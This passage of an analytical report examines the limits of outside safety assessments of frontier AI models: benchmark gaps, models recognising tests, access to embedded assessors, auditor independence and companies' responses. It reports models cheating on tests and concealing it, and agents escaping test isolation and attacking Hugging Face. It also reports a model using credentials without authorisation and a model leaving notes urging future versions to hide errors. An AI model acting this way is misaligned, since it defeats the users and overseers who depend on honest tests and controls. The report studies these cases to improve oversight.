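A more direct solution is to test on real conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its new flagship model. It took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated software labelled the replacements, and OpenAI used the labels to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the new model's turns would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's actual behaviour. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misbehaviour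 such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

For common failures, this is far better evidence than a benchmark score. But the sample includes only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it excludes conversations with images. The older model also wrote the earlier part of each conversation, so the method cannot show how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. OpenAI cautions that its labels are less precise for rare behaviours, which is a serious limitation when assessing rare failures. Only the developer has the conversations, so an outside assessor would need access to them or have to trust the forecast.

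Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the files and programs around them. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real session over a simulated one, it chose wrongly 42% of the time. With a perfect simulation, that figure would be 50%.

### Hazards nobody thought to test

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar risk. Five drew on problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but seldom treated as safety problems, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. Only two had designs that could reveal a failure nobody had foreseen.

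Readers often cannot tell what a benchmark leaves out, because only 72 of the 210 come with an explicit statement of the risks they do not cover. AIR 2024 is one of the better efforts, with a list of risks drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. The most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of the categories on that list. But the list contains only risks that a regulator or company had already written down.

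Even when a test produces a severe failure, the score may not show it. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, so an insulting reply and one recommending a fatal dose each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the designers gave a principled reason for the levels in only 14 of those. To estimate tail risk, an assessor would have to go back to the individual answers.

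The review counts benchmarks without weighting them by number of users. A developer can combine many narrow tests, and some assessors rely more on open-ended searches than on fixed prompts. The 81% figure therefore describes the available tools better than it describes any one company's testing.

Companies' written policies have a similar gap, as SaferAI's low scores for finding unidentified risks suggest. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 opinion piece by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, contrasts five developers' frameworks (some since replaced) with practice in mature industries, where people assume they have probably missed something important. The petroleum industry, for instance, often calls a risk "unknown" if the organisation has not formally documented it, even if an employee knew about it.

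Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from unlisted hazards. They accept that this estimate would be a guess, but argue that a guess can be criticised and revised only if it is stated. A developer could base its guess partly on how often its earlier assessments missed something, which requires someone to go back and check them.

### Models that recognise a test

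Current models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Assessors usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often this reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found mentions in 3.2% of samples in one test and 9% in another. OpenAI published both sets of results in its system card. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.2% to 16%, suggests that the figure depends heavily on the test.

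How much this matters depends on how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and the hospital has 2,000 clean results. If the model recognised 16% of the tests, the other 1,680 still count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.15% to 0.18%. If it recognised 95% of them, only 100 tests count and the bound is 3%, and if it recognised all of them, the results provide no bound. This calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test, but a scenario designed to provoke a severe failure is probably easier to recognise than a routine request.

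A fall in the number of mentions is therefore hard to interpret. Apollo said that GPT-5.6 Sol may be less aware of tests than GPT-5.5, or its awareness may be less visible. OpenAI found that in some tests, the model less often mentioned how it would be graded as training went on. The company also measures how well models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, because a model that can do this might be able to hide something. At a typical length, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is still low, but the rate roughly tripled in one generation.

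Awareness of being tested does not necessarily make a model behave better. A model that treats its surroundings as a toy environment may be more careless than it would be in real use. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This reasoning may be wrong. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

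OpenAI found a lot of metagaming in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks, and almost none in conversations it simulated from real traffic. Realistic inputs therefore help reduce both evaluation awareness and the mismatch between test and real inputs.

### How cheating changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

If a model cheats on a test, even a measurement of its ability can depend on how testers score the cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to half. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

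| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

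METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that it relied mostly on evidence other than this test.

The cheating was probably more informative about safety than the time horizon. METR reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. It found it mildly reassuring that these problems were discovered, because if OpenAI noticed and reported them, it would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

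By this reasoning, visible misbehaviour is somewhat reassuring, and its absence may be a warning. Assessors therefore need to know how well the developer's monitoring works to tell a well-behaved model from one that evades detection. METR says traditional testing before release cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The tested system and the deployed system

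OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for prohibited content without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so customers should see fewer failures than the same prompts produced in the tests. The difference may be very large for some failures. After agents in its hacking tests attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during such tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

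OpenAI designed that test after the event, and "could" suggests that a hundredfold is the favourable end of the range. But if that figure is even roughly right, one model can have two failure rates, one about a hundred times the other, and a rating is useful only if the assessor states which rate it describes.

Deployers can also make a model less safe. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. So a hospital that tells its assistant to keep going until every note is complete may be running a riskier system than the one tested. The same applies if it lets the assistant change prescriptions as well as draft text.

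A model's name does not always identify its version. In August 2026, OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, but a rating for "GPT-5.6 Sol" might refer to either one.

Safeguards can change between the last outside test and the launch. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration. The institute's earlier results therefore could not show whether the fix worked.

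### What assessors had found before the Hugging Face attack

The incidents of 2026 allow earlier assessments to be compared with later behaviour. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the controls meant to isolate them, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI had published the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

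That card and METR's post from June contain these findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, including some from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for hacking ability:

| Tester | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on well-defended software | No working exploit of critical severity |
| Irregular | Hacking challenges | Equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, with limits against well-defended targets |
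| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated company networks | Can attack small, weakly defended networks when directed to and already inside |
| UK AI Security Institute | Sabotage of AI safety research | No confirmed case of unprompted sabotage |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cheating in hacking tests | Attempts in 12% of samples |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | No evidence of substantially higher catastrophic risk than earlier models |
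| METR | Long software tasks | Unusually frequent cheating, some concealment |

Assessors had clearly flagged the tendency to break rules. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low. In one case from internal use, the model found and used login credentials without the user's authorisation. The UK institute had seen a minor version of the July events. When given an impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

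The impossible task turned out to be important. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks in the test that led to the attack, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Some agents kept attacking, though they gained nothing from it, because they had misjudged how the test would be scored. Apollo had already found that the model was often wrong about a test's purpose.

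OpenAI had also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could attack well-defended targets without human help, and concluded that the model was below "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. The July attack does not clearly refute that conclusion, because a different model, which the system card did not cover, carried out most of the attack. The agents also pooled discoveries and computing power from separate test runs, which made them more capable together than any one alone. The findings from Irregular and the UK institute cover the model's performance on set challenges, not what many agents could do by cooperating without permission.

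The outside tests missed the cooperation, but some people inside OpenAI had seen it. In late May, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both events came before the system card. The risk was still "unknown" by the petroleum industry's definition, because knowledge of it had not reached the people who needed to act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of the messages.

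The tests also ran without OpenAI's production safeguards or its chain-of-thought monitors. Two weeks before, METR had cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as a reason for reassurance, but that monitoring did not cover these tests, where the failure occurred. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports METR's view that monitoring can catch such behaviour, although OpenAI worked it out afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

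Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review only the events from July 7 to 13. Most public information about the missed signals in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Misconfigured tests and the UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

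After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An outside firm, Irregular, was involved in those tests.

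These breaches are hard to count as either successes or failures of prediction about a model. The tests were supposed to measure hacking ability, so the hazard was hardly unforeseen. The boundary between the test and the real world failed. A model's score does not cover the quality of the assessor's set-up, but during a test the assessor is in effect a deployer, putting the model to an unusually dangerous use, often with reduced safeguards. Whoever commissions such a test should want evidence about the test environment as well as the model.

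Tests before release can catch this kind of behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, shows. In a full simulation, with OpenAI's classifiers for hacking requests switched off, the pre-release model attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked to in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

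At those rates, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of showing at least one such attack by Astra, and fifty would have a 96% chance of showing at least one by GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor with the right scenario could therefore have found this tendency in GPT-5.6 Sol with a small test. Thousands of prompts asking for dangerous information would probably not have revealed it, because the failure occurs only when the model is acting on its own.

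The 29.2% figure applies to one kind of simulated task, without safeguards that OpenAI's customers would normally have around the model, so it does not estimate how often Astra attacks anything in ordinary use. The institute's report is good evidence that assessors can measure a known hazard before release. It is weaker evidence that they can discover an unknown one, because it came out in late September, after the July attack had made the hazard widely known.

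### How much three episodes can show

The Hugging Face attack, the misconfigured tests and the Astra result are too few cases to show how often assessments fail. If the first two count as misses and the third as a success, the 95% confidence interval for the share of misses would run from 9% to 99%, even if the three were a random sample of assessments.

We know of these three cases because something dramatic happened, so they are not a random sample. There is no matching count of models that assessors rated and that then caused no trouble. All three cases also involved agents with hacking skills in a test, at least two of them with reduced safeguards. They are therefore very weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and the hospital should not change its estimate of wrong doses much because of them.

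The July attack shows that a developer can publish a long assessment, with contributions from several competent outside groups, while a serious failure is already developing in its own test environment. It also shows that a warning can be accurate but too vague to act on. The warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "goes beyond the user's intent more often, at low absolute rates" was true, but it gave Hugging Face no reason to expect an intrusion.

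A useful estimate of how often assessments miss something would require a record of many assessments. Each prediction would have to be written down before release and checked after a fixed period, whether or not anything went wrong. The record would also have to include unreleased models, because one of them caused most of the damage in July.

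## What assessors can see, who pays them and what they may say

For three weeks in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

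The AI Safety Index reviewers were in the opposite position. They saw none of OpenAI's code, but OpenAI could not stop them from publishing a C grade. The premise that an assessor could see and report what mattered therefore combines three conditions, and an assessor can meet one without the others. Access covers what the assessor can examine and whether it has the time and staff to do so properly. Independence means that the assessor's income and future work do not depend on pleasing the company. Freedom to publish means that the company cannot block or rewrite an unfavourable finding. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic adds a fourth condition, expertise, which includes noticing when a test has failed because the model is only pretending to be aligned.

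Restrictions on publishing can undo much of the benefit of excellent access. Suppose an embedded assessor, one who works inside the company, has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if one exists and never raises a false alarm. A hospital initially puts the chance of such a flaw at 50%. If the assessor always publishes what it finds, a clean report lowers that chance to 17%. If only half of the unfavourable findings reach the public, a clean report lowers it only to 38%, even though the assessor knows just as much.

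### How much access supports how much confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme for grading access, which has four AI Assurance Levels. Each level requires all the evidence needed for the level below it, plus more. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence it adds | Conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
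|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
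| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across departments | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
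| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. The second check would show whether a rating for "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to the July version or the August one. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is lying. A level 3 auditor can detect most concealment. At level 4 the auditor assumes that a determined, well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues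 had in mind uses for level 4 such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they judged level 1 the best of existing practice. They thought level 2 was possible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from such audits, so their forecasts of what auditors will soon be able to do may be optimistic. They are frank, though, about what each level cannot detect.

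A higher level adds other kinds of evidence, such as incident records and monitoring logs, which may reveal more about rare failures than the tests do. It does not lower the upper bound that a clean record supports.

Assessors may also lack the time to review this evidence themselves, even when they have access to it. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave their three researchers two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

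### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". The four agreements the company announced on November 16 are more limited and vary widely.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
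| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Samples of saved versions, of the model's actions in training and tests, and of monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems |

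Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some behaviours and not others. Records from this stage can reveal things that a test of the finished model would not. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users. An assessor who could only send prompts to the released model would have had little chance of finding those notes.

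Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions in the reports. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

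The rules about staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report what it found. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether the gap was trivial or alarming.

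METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Brundage and colleagues describe one danger of such limits as "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that one system is well controlled but misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The largest training run is a sensible place to start, but most of the July attack came from an unreleased research model.

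Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is intended for early 2027. It will not be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on internal ones, the public might hear only about the released models.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. A blogger who wrote about the agreements thinks the work resembles contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make models safer, but a buyer should not treat it as an independent opinion on whether they are safe.

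Critics point out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to source code and training records goes well beyond what level 1 requires. But these assessors can't look everywhere an investigation might require, so their access seems to fall between levels 1 and 2.

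### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement with METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic's employees may otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

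This reverses OpenAI's default, which is to list the people who may talk. Anthropic lists only the subjects that are off limits, so an employee who notices something odd can take it to METR without first checking whether anyone has approved the conversation.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

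METR is the only assessor in this top tier. Middle-tier assessors see less but can also publish without approval, while bottom-tier assessors carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

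The tiers let both sides build trust gradually, and a company has reason to be careful with an assessor it does not know. But the tiers also give a new assessor the strongest reason to be agreeable in its first report, the one Anthropic has to approve. A reader who hears that "embedded assessors" have examined Anthropic needs to know which tier they were in.

Anthropic's other embedded assessor, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In September the companies were still working out the details of its access. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. That work gives it experience of how people use the systems, which many safety researchers lack, but also a commercial interest in clients trusting the technology, which makes it a less independent judge.

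METR's access at Anthropic looks close to level 2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, with some features of level 3. It is not the full access that level 3 requires, because it excludes model architecture. Level 3 also calls for several accredited auditors, an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the audited company.

### Why developers limit access, and what could replace the limits

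Developers have secrets to protect. An assessor who learns how a model was trained could take that knowledge to a competitor, and a stolen copy of the model would work without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. Privacy and export laws also restrict the sharing of some information, and a detailed description of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker.

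Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded assessors could publish as late as October 5. Both companies' leaders had promised editorial independence in September. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions and that it claimed approval rights only over reports by new assessors. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

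Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a term depends on what counts as confidential, and a company may regard information that an outsider needs to judge a risk as a trade secret. For example, a model's design may affect whether it reasons in text that people can read, and therefore whether a monitor can catch it planning something harmful.

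Less direct forms of influence are harder to spot. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a second-hand account of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. If that is right, nobody suppressed a finding, but the changes might have given a different impression to a reader who skimmed the report.

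Some protections reduce the risk of leaks without weakening the assessment much. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential data but play no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. An assessor can also run tests inside a secure computing environment, where the company cannot see the test questions and the assessor cannot copy the model. OpenMined, a software project, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

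Other protections would reduce what assessors can learn. Reuters reported that one proposal would have company employees observe the embedded team, but staff may be less candid with a colleague watching. Another would stop someone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. That would protect secrets, but an assessor who has seen a failure at one company is more likely to think to look for it at another.

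A workable compromise on redactions is to let the assessor see the full text and comment on the cuts. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, judging both the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic report, METR pointed out that the conclusions relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR had seen some of this evidence but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

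METR went further in October and proposed that developers allow assessors to interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about limits on their access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. A company would then have to weigh keeping something secret against the risk of a worse audit opinion.

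### When the rated company chooses and pays

An assessor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to soften bad news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote bills on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that auditors tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay for ratings, faced a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis.

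The best experimental evidence on this incentive comes from a 2013 study of pollution audits, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different auditing system for two years. They chose these plants' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

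Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. So more than half of the plants with a passing report must have been over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the improvement.

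Actual pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that polluted most. Because reported pollution rose, a regulator who looked only at the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that central payment alone would have worked. Fear of a repeat measurement may have mattered more than the source of the fee. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a technician can return to a chimney and measure it again. Repeat tests of an AI system can expose an assessor that hides common failures, but if a failure occurs once in a million uses, a second assessor's clean record would be as uninformative as the first's and couldn't show whether the first assessor's judgement was sound.

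Someone could adapt the method by giving assessors models with planted faults and paying them according to how many they find. This would use the positive controls that Kaur recommends to check the assessors themselves. It would reward honesty and skill, but only for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

Pooled funding is a more immediate option. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggested that companies and governments pay into a common fund for assessors, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An assessor's next fee would then depend less on what it had reported. But if developers still chose their assessors, the assessors would have a reason to please them.

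METR refused payment for its review of the Hugging Face attack, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot do this kind of work unless developers give it access. In its early pilots, it also received non-public access and free computing credits from developers, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. An unpaid assessor can be financially independent and still worry that developers won't invite it back. Random assignment of assessors, or a body with the power to insist on access, would address that worry more directly than changing who pays.

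### The OpenAI dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing intellectual property. The researchers' joint letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from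 material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and would go ahead with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal's sources had said the alleged misconduct involved giving confidential information to a third-party safety organisation, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

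Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say nobody told them. The company may have had a good reason that it cannot discuss, or it may have used a secrecy rule to remove critics. Or the researchers may have committed a breach that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less outspoken.

The effect on other employees matters to assessors whichever account is true. OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, but not which disclosure went too far. The three warned of a chilling effect in their letter, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also describes. A cautious employee could reasonably decide to answer an assessor's questions but volunteer nothing.

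A written rule about what employees may tell an assessor would protect staff who follow it and make genuine leaks easier to prove. It would help more if employees could get quick answers in doubtful cases. OpenAI's November terms list who may talk to Apollo, but an employee who is not on the list may be even more reluctant to ask.

### What companies do after an outside finding

A developer may change nothing even when an assessor has good access and can publish freely. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) attempts to measure how often companies respond. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler collected 449 reports on advanced AI models from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026.

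The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings from the reports. Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. A narrower group of 179 met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

The researchers counted a company's response as adequate only if it included a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no adequate response. The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one involved binding action.

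The 86% would include problems that a developer fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the assessor, so it is not the share of findings that companies ignored. OpenAI's response to the summer review of its monitoring system is hard to classify. It told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and it said publicly that the findings had helped strengthen them. The public statement is probably too general to count as a response under the Belfer definition, yet OpenAI may have fixed everything. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

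If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings, the true share without a response would be 43%. If they had silently fixed nine tenths, it would be less than 9%. The study's data don't show how many were fixed, and a deployer can't tell either. A hospital that reads about a flaw in its supplier's model usually has to ask the supplier whether the flaw is still there, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

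The researchers compared AI assessment with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They want formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem, verifying the fix and following up. Verification seems the most valuable of these, because a public response alone could be as uninformative as no response. Verification would also keep the assessor involved after the report, when the developer might otherwise reintroduce the flaw.

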